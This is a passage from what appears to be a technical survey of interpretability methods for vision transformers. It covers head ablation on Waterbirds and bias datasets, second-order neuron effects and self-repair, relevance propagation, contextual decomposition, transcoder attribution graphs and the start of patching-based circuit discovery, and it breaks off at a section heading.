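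CAAP doesn't fully solve the problem of locating evidence in the photograph either, because the activations it inserts come from a run on the full image and may already include information from other patches. A background token that stored information about the zebra could get a high value even if its own pixels showed only grass. This might help explain CAAP's weaker pointing score on DINOv2-L (41%), since some background tokens in DINOv2 models hold information about the whole image, but Izadi and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They also acknowledge that mixing activations from a photograph and a blank image puts the network in an unusual state.

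None of the ten methods compared with CAAP was a linear decomposition. Token contributions and CAAP both beat Chefer and colleagues' method, but in separate studies that used different measures, so the results don't show which of the two is better. It would be straightforward to compare them directly by ranking the patches by their token contributions, then running the deletion and insertion tests used for CAAP on the same CLIP model.

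## Testing a decomposition by removing a spurious cue

If a model recognises water birds partly by the water behind them, some of its attention heads must carry information about the background. If a decomposition correctly identifies those heads, removing their contributions should make the model's answers depend less on the background. This tests whether the decomposition has labelled the heads correctly, which segmentation does not test.

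### The Waterbirds dataset

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, so the background is a spurious cue. Bird and background define four groups, two matched (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land) and two mismatched.

In most of the training images, the bird matches its background. *SegDebias* (2025) reports that waterbirds on land, the rarest group, make up 2% of the training set. If 95% of the images in a test were matched, a classifier that used only the background would score 95% overall but 0% on both mismatched groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies worst.

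Zero-shot CLIP learns nothing from the Waterbirds training images, so any reliance on the background comes from its original image–text pairs.

### Removing the location heads by hand

Gandelsman and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on their three OpenCLIP models:

1. Label the late heads with TextSpan, using ImageNet images.
2. Read the labels and pick out every head whose role is "geolocation" or "image location".
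3. Replace the direct contributions of those heads with their averages.
4. Classify the Waterbirds images zero-shot and compute the accuracy for each group.

As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Model | Location heads ablated | Best of five random ablations | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
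| ViT-H/14 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 37.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.9 | 57.7 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 45.6 |

Ablating the location heads helped more than random ablation in every model, but the 25-point gain in ViT-L/14 overstates how much the labels contributed, because random ablation alone gave that model 10 points. In ViT-B/16, random ablation gave 6.7 of the 11.9 points. In the largest model, random ablation didn't help, and ablating the location heads added only 6.1 points.

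The best of five random sets of heads is a demanding control, but it doesn't show how much random results vary. It also doesn't match the random heads to the chosen ones by layer, which matters because early heads have almost no direct effect.

One likely reason that removing random heads helps is that many heads carry some information about places. In layer 20 of the ViT-L/14, at least 12 of the 16 heads have a named place among their first five TextSpan descriptions, so ten random heads could easily include several of them. Some heads may also simply be unhelpful. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that ablating automatically selected heads improves CLIP's image representations in general, so a gain on Waterbirds may be unrelated to backgrounds.

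The experiment doesn't show that the method would reveal a cue nobody suspected. Although the labels came from ImageNet, not from Waterbirds, the people who chose the heads knew which cue they wanted to remove, which is fine for repairing a known problem.

### What happened in each group

The results for the four groups show both the benefit and the drawback of the edit. Each cell gives accuracy before and after ablating the location heads.

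| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Accuracy improved for both mismatched groups in all three models. It fell by 1.0 to 7.5 points for waterbirds on water, as expected if the water had been helping the models classify them correctly. Overall accuracy still rose by 7 to 11 points.

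These figures also suggest that the edit worked better on ViT-H/14 than its worst-group accuracy implies. We can measure the effect of the background by subtracting accuracy on the mismatched background from accuracy on the matched one for each kind of bird, then averaging the two differences. The average difference fell from 37 to 18 points in both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and from 29 to 15 in ViT-H/14, so the edit roughly halved it in every model. ViT-H/14 scored badly on its worst group mainly because it tends to call birds landbirds on either background, which removing location heads doesn't fix.

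An invented example shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird". The bird contributes +0.2 if it is a waterbird and −0.2 if it is a landbird, and one head contributes +0.3 for a water background and −0.3 for a land background. In the last two columns, that head's contribution is replaced with its average over a dataset, with a different dataset for each column.

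| Image | Original score | Average from half land, half water (0) | Average from 90% land (−0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.04 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.04 |
| Landbird on water | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.44 |
| Landbird on land | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.44 |

Both ablations remove all influence of the background. With the balanced average, the model classifies every bird correctly. The other average pushes all the scores towards "landbird", so the model calls every bird a landbird and worst-group accuracy is zero. Worst-group accuracy can therefore be poor even when the cue is gone, and a good score may partly reflect a lucky shift in the balance between classes.

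### Choosing components by score

Balasubramanian and colleagues selected components using their score for how strongly a component encodes a feature, rather than by reading labels. In each model, they took the ten components that scored highest for "location" relative to "bird" and replaced their contributions with averages over Waterbirds. They also rebuilt the dataset without backgrounds that already contained birds, since a landbird pasted next to a real duck has no clear correct answer.

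| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 72.7 → 79.0 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 87.4 → 91.3 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 90.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 98.3 → 98.6 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 92.7 → 94.4 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 87.5 → 88.7 |

The approach also works on models other than CLIP. The selection no longer requires a person to judge 64 lists, although someone still has to name the cue. DINOv2 had little room to improve. Swin and MaxViT each gained less than four points, which fits the earlier finding that their features are spread over many components.

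In CLIP, however, accuracy in the matched groups fell sharply, from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. The edit made accuracy much less dependent on the background, but the losses in the matched groups were nearly half as large as the gains in the mismatched groups. Balasubramanian and colleagues report no ablation of random components, which is a serious omission because ablating random heads had already improved one CLIP model by 10 points.

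### Finding the heads by contrast

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) finds the heads from the model's mistakes instead of from text descriptions. It uses only mismatched images, where the bird and the background point to different answers. When the model gets such an image wrong, it has probably relied on the background.

For each image, the method computes how much each head contributes to one class over the other and records the head that contributes most. It then compares how often each head comes first on wrongly and correctly classified images. Suppose head A comes first on 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, while head B comes first on 15% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones (invented values). The method treats A as carrying the cue and B as carrying information about the bird. To filter out noise, the method requires the difference between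 the two rates to exceed one divided by the number of heads that ever come first.

The method then makes two edits. It mean-ablates the cue heads, and it amplifies the class heads. For the second edit, which Yeo and colleagues call knowledge injection, GPT-4o lists visual differences between the classes. The difference between two text vectors gives a direction $u$, and each class head's output $z$ becomes

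$$z + \frac{\langle z, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}\,u,$$

which doubles the part of the output that lies along $u$.

Yeo and colleagues tested the edits separately on Waterbirds and also repeated the ablation of hand-picked location heads. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablate hand-picked location heads | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
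| Ablate cue heads found by contrast | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Amplify class heads | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Ablate cue heads and amplify class heads | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both edits on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Most of the combined gain comes from amplification. Ablation alone adds 7 to 13 points, about as much as ablating the hand-picked heads in two models and much less in ViT-L/14, where the contrast method selects a single cue head. The random control tests both edits together, so it shows that amplifying the wrong heads does great damage but doesn't measure the effect of random ablation alone.

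Repeating the hand-picked ablation produced gains of 8 to 17 points, which supports the 2023 result. But the unmodified ViT-H/14 scored 50.3% in the repeat and 37.2% in 2023, possibly because the class text was worded differently. This difference is about twice the gain from ablating location heads in that model in 2023. Gandelsman and colleagues describe their edit as mean-ablation in the text but as zeroing in one caption. The inconsistency probably matters little, because Yeo and colleagues found no difference between replacing contributions with averages and with zeros.

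The contrast method requires identifying which images are mismatched. When Yeo and colleagues used CLIP's guesses about the background instead of true labels, the combined edit still reached 75.5% in ViT-L/14 and 73.7% in ViT-H/14, but only 61.8% in ViT-B/16.

Large gains are possible without finding any heads. In the same comparison, Ortho-Cali, which adjusts CLIP's text vectors and leaves the image encoder alone, raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy to 73.3% but cut ViT-H/14's to 18.1%. Training small adapter networks on top of CLIP gave between 83.2% and 87.5%. Head ablation takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but training is the better choice for someone who only wants a more accurate bird classifier.

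### Background heads and association heads

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether their cue heads represent the background itself or its association with a kind of bird. They had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird and found that a different head contributed most to correct answers. Ablating the heads that contributed most to this task harmed background classification much more than ablating the original cue heads did.

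Yeo and colleagues then tested the model on both properties at once, with texts such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Ablating the cue heads reduced performance only slightly, so the model could still recognise both bird and background. The researchers conclude that these heads encode the association between the two. If so, removing them is a more precise repair than removing every location head, because it leaves the model able to describe the scene.

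The results would look similar, though, if the cue heads carried a smaller share of the background information than the other heads. Another analysis favours the association interpretation, because the cue heads responded to caption words about both birds and backgrounds, while the background heads responded mainly to words about backgrounds. Even if that interpretation is right, we don't know whether the cue heads form the association or receive it from earlier layers.

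### Testing the same heads on other photographs

CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in common and unusual habitats, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Yeo and colleagues reused the cue heads they had found on Waterbirds and let the model choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With both edits, accuracy on the unusual photographs rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Ablating the hand-picked location heads lowered that accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points and widened the gap between common and unusual habitats.

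This result is much weaker than the one on Waterbirds, but more relevant to ordinary photographs. Waterbirds has two classes and artificial backgrounds. With 1,000 classes, information about the scene probably helps the model rule out many wrong answers, so removing it lowers accuracy even when the habitat is unusual.

### Gender and age

Another test concerns social bias, with a person's gender as the spurious cue instead of the background. GenderBias-VL contains generated images of men and women in 177 occupations. Yeo and colleagues used 25 occupations to find the heads and the other 152 for testing. They measured the accuracy gap between men and women in the ten most biased occupations, so lower values are better.

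| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Ablate cue heads | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Both edits on random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |
| Both edits on chosen heads | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |

Applying both edits to random heads reduced this gap more than ablating the correctly identified heads did. Much of the main reported improvement therefore doesn't depend on finding where CLIP represents gender, although both edits work better on the correctly identified heads.

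A cleaner test used FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by gender. Yeo and colleagues searched it with texts such as "A photo of a evil person" and measured how unevenly the results split between men and women. There were no classes to amplify, so they only ablated the gender heads found on GenderBias-VL. The imbalance fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B/16, from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L/14, and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H/14. Ablating these heads therefore also reduced gender imbalance on a new dataset and task, but by much less in the larger models.

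*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* has the best control of these studies. Ablating four of the 384 heads in a ViT-L/14 reduced the paper's measure of gender bias by only 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. Ablating four random heads from the same layers changed the measure by 0.000 ± 0.002, so the reduction is specific to the chosen heads.

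The same analysis did not locate age bias in particular heads. One head appeared in the rankings for both gender and age, and ablating it reduced gender bias while slightly increasing age bias for images of guards. Madasu and colleagues argue that the heads with the clearest labels improve performance but amplify bias, so removing bias may reduce accuracy.

Researchers disagree about which datasets reveal a bias to remove. *SegDebias* uses hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, on the grounds that CLIP often relies on gendered facial features there. Yeo and colleagues found no significant bias in zero-shot CLIP on that dataset and left it out.

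### When removing the heads has no specific effect

Chest X-rays often have text in a corner, such as a hospital's label, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head in a ViT-B/16 that gave much more attention to the top-left corner than to the centre in 123 of 200 X-rays. When they filled in the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% in those images and hardly changed in the other 77.

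Muhumuza and Kalenzi then zeroed the head in a classifier fine-tuned on X-rays. The prediction changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Zeroing three heads at once changed the prediction for 9.8% of the affected images and 11.7% of the others. Neither difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.340 and p = 0.532). They conclude that other components also carry the cue.

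Another possibility is that the classifier made little use of the text. The researchers selected the head by its attention, which doesn't show what it outputs, and their inpainting experiment measured changes in attention, not in diagnoses. They selected the other two heads for having focused attention, with no comparable evidence that those heads respond to the text. A more direct test would be to inpaint the corner and check whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, the text has no effect on the diagnosis that an ablation could remove.

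### What a successful removal establishes

If ablating the chosen heads reduces the influence of the background, and ablating comparable random heads doesn't, then information about the background reached the output through the direct paths of the chosen heads. This conclusion is fairly secure because the ablation changes nothing else in the network. The ablation is also useful beyond the test if the gain exceeds the losses in other groups.

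The ablation doesn't show how the network detected the background. Earlier layers may have detected it, and the late heads may only have copied the result. The ablation also doesn't rule out other routes from the cue to the output. In the 2023 experiment, about half of the accuracy gap between backgrounds remained. Since the ablated heads wrote the same vector for every image, the remaining gap must have come through other terms in the sum.

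A convincing test needs these controls:

- **Evidence that the model uses the cue.** Change only the background, or remove only the text, and check that the model's answers change before looking for the heads responsible.
- **Random heads matched in number and layer.** Draw many sets, apply exactly the same edit to each, and report the average and the spread as well as the best result.
- **Held-out cues.** Choose the heads on one dataset and test them on another with the same kind of cue. Then test a different cue, such as colour when the heads are supposed to carry location, which the edit should leave alone.
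- **Accuracy for every group.** Report the matched groups as well as the worst one, and do so for the random sets too. Otherwise a general shift towards one class can look like the removal of a cue.

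## Following contributions through later layers

Ablating a late head's contribution can show that information about the background reached the output through that head, but not where the head got it. Several methods trace contributions further back by either holding the network's non-linear steps fixed or dividing them up by a rule. They can then follow a component's output through later layers without patching each connection in turn.

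### From a neuron through one attention layer

In their 2024 study of CLIP's MLP neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues add one step to the direct sum. Their "second-order lens" measures a neuron's contribution to the output through later attention heads.

Let $p_i^{l,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ at token $i$, and let $w^{l,n}$ be the neuron's column in the MLP's second matrix. The neuron adds the vector $p_i^{l,n} w^{l,n}$ to the residual stream at token $i$. Its direct effect on the output is $P\,p_0^{l,n} w^{l,n}$, because the encoder reads only token 0, the class token.

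A later head takes a weighted sum of all the tokens, so it also picks up whatever the neuron added to them. Head $h$ in layer $l'$ multiplies the neuron's vector by its value-output matrix and by $\alpha_i^{l',h}$, the class token's attention weight for token $i$. Projecting the result and summing over tokens, heads and later layers gives the second-order effect:

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i} \big(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big).$$

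The first bracket is a number that depends on the image. The second is a vector that depends only on the network's weights.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at one patch and 0 everywhere else, and only two later heads attend to that patch (all values are invented). Head 1 gives the patch an attention weight of 0.5, and its fixed vector has a dot product of 0.10 with the text vector for "zebra". For head 2, the weight is 0.1 and the dot product is −0.20. The neuron's second-order contribution to the zebra score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.06.

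Layer normalisation now occurs twice, before the later attention block and before the projection. Gandelsman and colleagues treat both as they treated the final normalisation in the direct sum, so the second bracket still varies slightly with the image.

The formula for a neuron's second-order effect leaves out its effect on later neurons and on the queries and keys of later heads. A neuron could therefore change the output substantially by changing which tokens a head attends to, and still have a second-order effect near zero.

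### What the lens finds in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer at a time and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In a ViT-L/14, the drops were smaller and spread over more layers.

Each neuron matters for very few images. The researchers kept a neuron's second-order effect only on the images where it was largest, under 2% of the total. On all the others, they replaced it with its average. Accuracy hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they instead applied the average to the 100 images where each neuron's effect was largest.

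A neuron's effect also lies roughly along one direction in the space that images share with text. Replacing $\phi_n^l(I)$ with a multiple of one fixed vector, plus a constant, barely reduced accuracy. However, in layer 9 the first principal component (the direction that captures the most variation) explains only 48.2% of the variance. The variation in other directions evidently matters little for ImageNet classification.

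The formula helps explain this result. A neuron's effect through any single head must lie along one line, because $P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$ is fixed apart from the scaling. Different heads could send the neuron's output in different directions, so the result suggests that the heads carrying it mostly send it in similar directions or that a few heads account for most of the effect.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* tested directions for neuron-head pairs and for neurons in a CLIP ResNet, which has only one attention layer. Using one direction per neuron-head pair left accuracy at the original 70.7%, as it must algebraically. Using one direction per neuron gave 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron gave 70.0%.

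Because these directions lie in the same space as the text vectors, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe each one as a weighted sum of a few texts. Many neurons responded to several unrelated things. One neuron's descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a yacht.

### Ablating the path and ablating the neuron

The researchers then compared the lens with an ordinary intervention on layer 9 of the ViT-B/32. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and recomputed the rest of the network. They call the result the "indirect effect", but it is the total effect as defined earlier, because everything after the neurons responds to the change.

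| Effect | Accuracy after mean-ablation | Variance explained by first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Total | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Removing one kind of path does far more damage than replacing the neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components compensate for an earlier one's missing contribution.

McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in their language model by recording the direct effect of every layer, replacing one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and recording the direct effects again. The sum of the changes in later layers is the compensation. It had two sources:

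- A later attention layer contributed more than before. This is the "Hydra effect" of the paper's title.
- Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less.

The second source does not require a backup component. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later MLP always cancels 60% of what the head wrote, so together they add 0.4. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the score falls by only 0.4, although the head's direct effect was 1.0.

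Around layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs, and a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. McGrath and colleagues had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so self-repair can't simply be a product of dropout.

The CLIP comparison could mean that the lens reveals the neurons' roles, which compensation hides from ordinary ablation. It could also mean that the lens measures an effect that doesn't appear when someone intervenes on the neurons. No real change to layer 9 would produce the 29.6%, because the calculation uses the averaged terms in the output but keeps the activity of every later layer unchanged.

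Self-repair may also not explain the whole 22.7-point gap. Unlike McGrath and colleagues, Gandelsman and colleagues didn't measure how later components responded. The two ablations also use different averages. Fixing a neuron's activation at its average for each token still lets later heads weight the tokens differently on each image, while averaging $\phi_n^l$ removes that variation too. The effect of this difference is probably small, but the comparison doesn't separate it from self-repair.

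One experiment supports the first reading because it tests CLIP without changing its internals. For each of five pairs of classes, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 100 neurons whose directions most affected the choice between the two. They found unrelated words associated with the same neurons and used an image generator to add the things these words described to pictures of one class. They then counted how many of 100 pictures CLIP assigned to the other class.

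Words from the second-order directions fooled CLIP most often in every pair, with 22.7 images for dogs and deer and between 5.3 and 8.0 for the others. Words from the total effects fooled it with 6.3 images for dogs and deer and at most 2.8 for the rest. But the researchers reduced the total effects to their first principal component, which captures little of them, so this was a weak baseline.

The second-order effect therefore seems the better guide to what a neuron contributes in a normal run, while the total effect is the right measurement for predicting what happens when the neuron is removed. McGrath and colleagues ask whether "responsibility" for an answer belongs to the component that acted or to the ones that would have compensated for its removal, but neither measurement is enough to answer that question.

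### Small direct terms, important MLPs

These results show that MLPs matter for classification, even though their direct terms hardly affect accuracy. Averaging the second-order effects of a single MLP layer left the ViT-B/32 at 29.6% accuracy. Recomputing the network after ablating the neurons is very unlikely to have raised accuracy, so averaging the second-order effects must have lowered it by at least 22.7 points.

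Much of what the late heads pass on therefore comes from the MLPs. In the direct sum, all of it counts as the heads' contribution because they are the last to write it to the residual stream.

### Why longer paths multiply

One could extend the lens to neurons that act through two heads in succession, then three. The number of paths grows quickly. In a ViT-B/16, each of the 12 MLPs has 3,072 neurons and each layer has 12 heads. A path from a neuron through $k$ later heads needs one layer for the neuron and $k$ later layers for the heads, which gives

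$$\binom{12}{k+1} \times 3072 \times 12^k$$

possible paths.

| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 (direct) | 36,864 |
| 1 (second-order) | 2,433,024 |
| 2 | 97,320,960 |
| 3 | 2,627,665,920 |

These counts ignore which token each head reads from. Including the token turns the 2.4 million second-order paths into about 479 million terms per image. The counts also leave out paths through a second MLP, which have no separate contributions unless some rule divides up the MLP's non-linear function.

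Most long paths may contribute little, since earlier work on residual image classifiers, cited by McGrath and colleagues, found that most of the effective paths were short. But a small average contribution can add up over billions of paths, and the second-order term doesn't bound the remainder. Even for the one-step calculation, Gandelsman and colleagues needed five days on one A100 GPU to ablate the second-order effects layer by layer in a ViT-L/14.

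If every step is linear, multiplying the matrices of successive layers adds up all the paths between two points, including long ones, without listing them. Nonlinear steps make this difficult, and researchers have tried several rules for handling them.

### Relevance through the softmax

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the score for a class. It divides the score among the inputs of the last operation, then divides each share among the inputs of the operation before, until it reaches the image. If every step preserves the total, the shares still add up to the score.

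Older versions treat attention weights as constants and send all the relevance through the values, much as the direct sum does. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send some of it through the attention weights to the queries and keys. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, their method gives half the relevance of a product to each factor. At the softmax it multiplies each input by its gradient. If the attention weight $\alpha_j$ has relevance $R_j$, the score $s_i$ then receives

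$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R_i - \alpha_i \sum_j R_j\Big).$$

In the direct sum for the earlier example of a head with two tokens, token 1 (score 2, weight 0.88, value 0) contributed nothing, and token 2 (score 0, weight 0.12, value 1) supplied the whole output of 0.12.

AttnLRP assigns 0.06 to token 2's value and 0.06 to its attention weight. The softmax rule then assigns about 2 × (0 − 0.88 × 0.06), or roughly −0.1, to token 1's score and 0 to token 2's score. The negative sign is correct because token 1's score reduced the attention on token 2. But the shares add up to about −0.05 instead of 0.12. The size of token 1's share is also a poor predictor of an intervention's effect, since setting its score to 0 raised the output by 0.38.

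*A Close Look* explains the mismatch by noting that a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. Part of its output therefore acts like a constant that doesn't come from any input.

In an ablation reported in *HiLRP* (2026), the softmax rule kept 0.29 of the total relevance, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights stayed fixed. On a ViT-B, the softmax rule located objects better but more than doubled the conservation error. *HiLRP* keeps the weights fixed by default despite the worse localisation, which is sensible when the goal is to measure how much each part contributed.

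Relevance can also be lost at the position embeddings, to which AttnLRP assigns none. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) assigns them relevance and finds that heatmaps built from this positional relevance alone perform about as well on vision transformers as AttnLRP's.

Relevance propagation is attractive mainly because it is fast. According to the *AttnLRP* abstract, the method takes about as much computation as a single backward pass and assigns relevance to internal activations as well as to the input.

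### Splitting every activation in two

Contextual decomposition works forwards from a chosen component. It splits every later activation into a sum $\beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ is the part that comes from the component and $\gamma$ is the rest. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to transformers as CD-T. CD-T usually starts with $\beta$ as a head's output minus its average and $\gamma$ as the average, which matches the logic of mean-ablation.

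Linear steps apply to the two parts separately. For attention, CD-T computes the relevant part as though nothing else existed:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{weights}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta_{\mathrm{key}}^{\top}\beta_{\mathrm{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \beta_{\mathrm{out}} = \beta_{\mathrm{weights}}\,\beta_{\mathrm{value}}.$$

Everything else in the head's actual output goes into $\gamma$. Unlike the second-order lens, this lets a component influence where later heads look.

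Hsu and colleagues describe the equations as free of approximation. The two parts always add up to the true activation, but the way it is split between them is a convention that can give strange results. In the earlier two-token head, a component that only raises the value of token 1 from 0 to 1 leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it really adds 0.88 to the output. In CD-T, its relevant scores are all zero, which the softmax turns into equal weights of 0.5. CD-T therefore assigns 0.5 to the component and puts the other 0.38 in $\gamma$.

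To build a circuit, Hsu and colleagues find the heads with the largest relevant part at the output, then the heads most relevant to those, and so on back through the model. They remove heads that don't help, and stop when the circuit performs about as well as the model or no longer improves. Relevance at an internal head is the size of $\beta$ divided by the size of $\gamma$. This ratio ignores sign, so a head that works against the answer can rank highly.

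CD-T's rankings agreed closely with circuits that other researchers had already worked out by hand for three language tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.97. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC, an automated patching method, often took hours. However, the manual circuits reproduced the models' behaviour better than CD-T circuits of the same size. The experiments covered only attention heads in language models. Much of the information in CLIP passes through MLPs on its way to the heads, so a head-only circuit might leave out more in a vision transformer.

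### Attribution graphs over transcoder features

Attribution graphs account for the MLPs by replacing them with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, with only a few hidden units active at a time. Researchers call these units features and hope that each represents one recognisable thing, unlike the neuron that responds to both limousines and yachts. A sparse autoencoder also produces such features, but it only reconstructs activations at one point. Because a transcoder approximates the MLP's computation, researchers can use it to trace how earlier features affect later ones.

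Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about images. They trained a transcoder for each of its 34 MLPs and allowed 48 active features at a time. For a given image and prompt, they then froze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the on-or-off state of each feature. Between any two features the network is now linear, and the contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

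$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J_{s\to t}\, f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)}$ is the decoder vector that $s$ writes, and $f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the encoder vector that $t$ responds to. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ sums all the frozen paths from $s$ to $t$.

This resembles the second-order formula, with a feature in place of the neuron and a later feature in place of the output. $J_{s\to t}$ combines the attention paths and each edge ends at the next feature, so long paths don't need to be listed individually. The contributions into a feature add up to its input before the non-linear function, as long as the graph includes an error node for what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

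As in the direct sum, frozen attention weights mean that the graph can't explain why a head looked where it did.

Yang and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features and seeing how the model's answer changed. In one test, they gave the model a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed the features for the appearance of Mars and switched on features from a graph for Earth. Later features and the answer changed to ones about Earth.

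This intervention is better evidence than the graph alone. But it was run on the model with the transcoders in place of its MLPs, so it is direct evidence of how the replacement model behaves and only indirect evidence of how Gemma does. The results were also judged by inspection, with no measure of how often such edits work or how they compare with edits to random features.

The graph also doesn't explain the vision transformer, because it starts after the image has been encoded. Gemma's image encoder, a SigLIP model, turns each picture into 4,096 patch tokens and pools them into the 256 image tokens that the graph starts with. The researchers used attention maps to study the earlier steps, but found them hard to read and sometimes misleading.

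In one of the researchers' own examples, Gemma answers "5" when given a picture of a hand with six fingers. The graph has a path from the image tokens, through features for a hand and the number five, to that answer, and the researchers found no feature for six. They couldn't tell whether the encoder had failed to represent the extra finger or the language model had not used that information. Finding out would require tracing the encoder too.

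Other work applies transcoders to related models. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in diffusion transformers, which generate images. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) links words in a caption to regions of the picture.

Tracing contributions through later layers takes far more computation and human work than a direct sum. Training Yang and colleagues' transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. A graph for one simple question took another 20 minutes on one GPU, and finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took 20 GPU-hours. People then had to group the features by hand into a circuit small enough to read.

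## Finding a circuit by patching

The methods that trace contributions through later layers need a rule for every nonlinear step, and their results depend on that rule. Patching needs no such rule because the network itself recomputes everything after the connection being tested. Researchers test the connections in turn and discard those that make little difference to the network's answer, and the remaining connections form a circuit.

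In April 2026 Żukowska and colleagues introduced Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), which they describe as the first search of this kind over the connections of a vision transformer.

### From neurons to connections

Research on circuits in vision models started with neurons. Early work on convolutional networks studied how interpretable features combine across layers. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues (2024) extracted the subnetworks that recognise particular concepts and changed a model's predictions by editing them. In 2025, Wang and colleagues searched vision transformers for "influential neuron paths", sequences of neurons whose joint activity drives a prediction.

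A list of neurons shows which parts matter but not how information travels between them. A neuron may also take part in several behaviours, so removing it disrupts all of them, whereas cutting one of its connections can leave the other behaviours intact.

Researchers working on language models had already begun studying connections. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed that in many circuit studies, researchers chose a behaviour and a metric, drew the network as a graph, then patched it until only the necessary connections remained. They automated the patching in an algorithm called ACDC. They tested it on GPT-2 Small's ability to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Vi-CD adapts ACDC to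 images.

Software was another obstacle. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source toolkit that lets researchers access the activations of more than 75 vision and video transformers in the same way. It also connects to ACDC. Żukowska and colleagues used Prisma to run the methods they compared with Vi-CD.

### Patching one component

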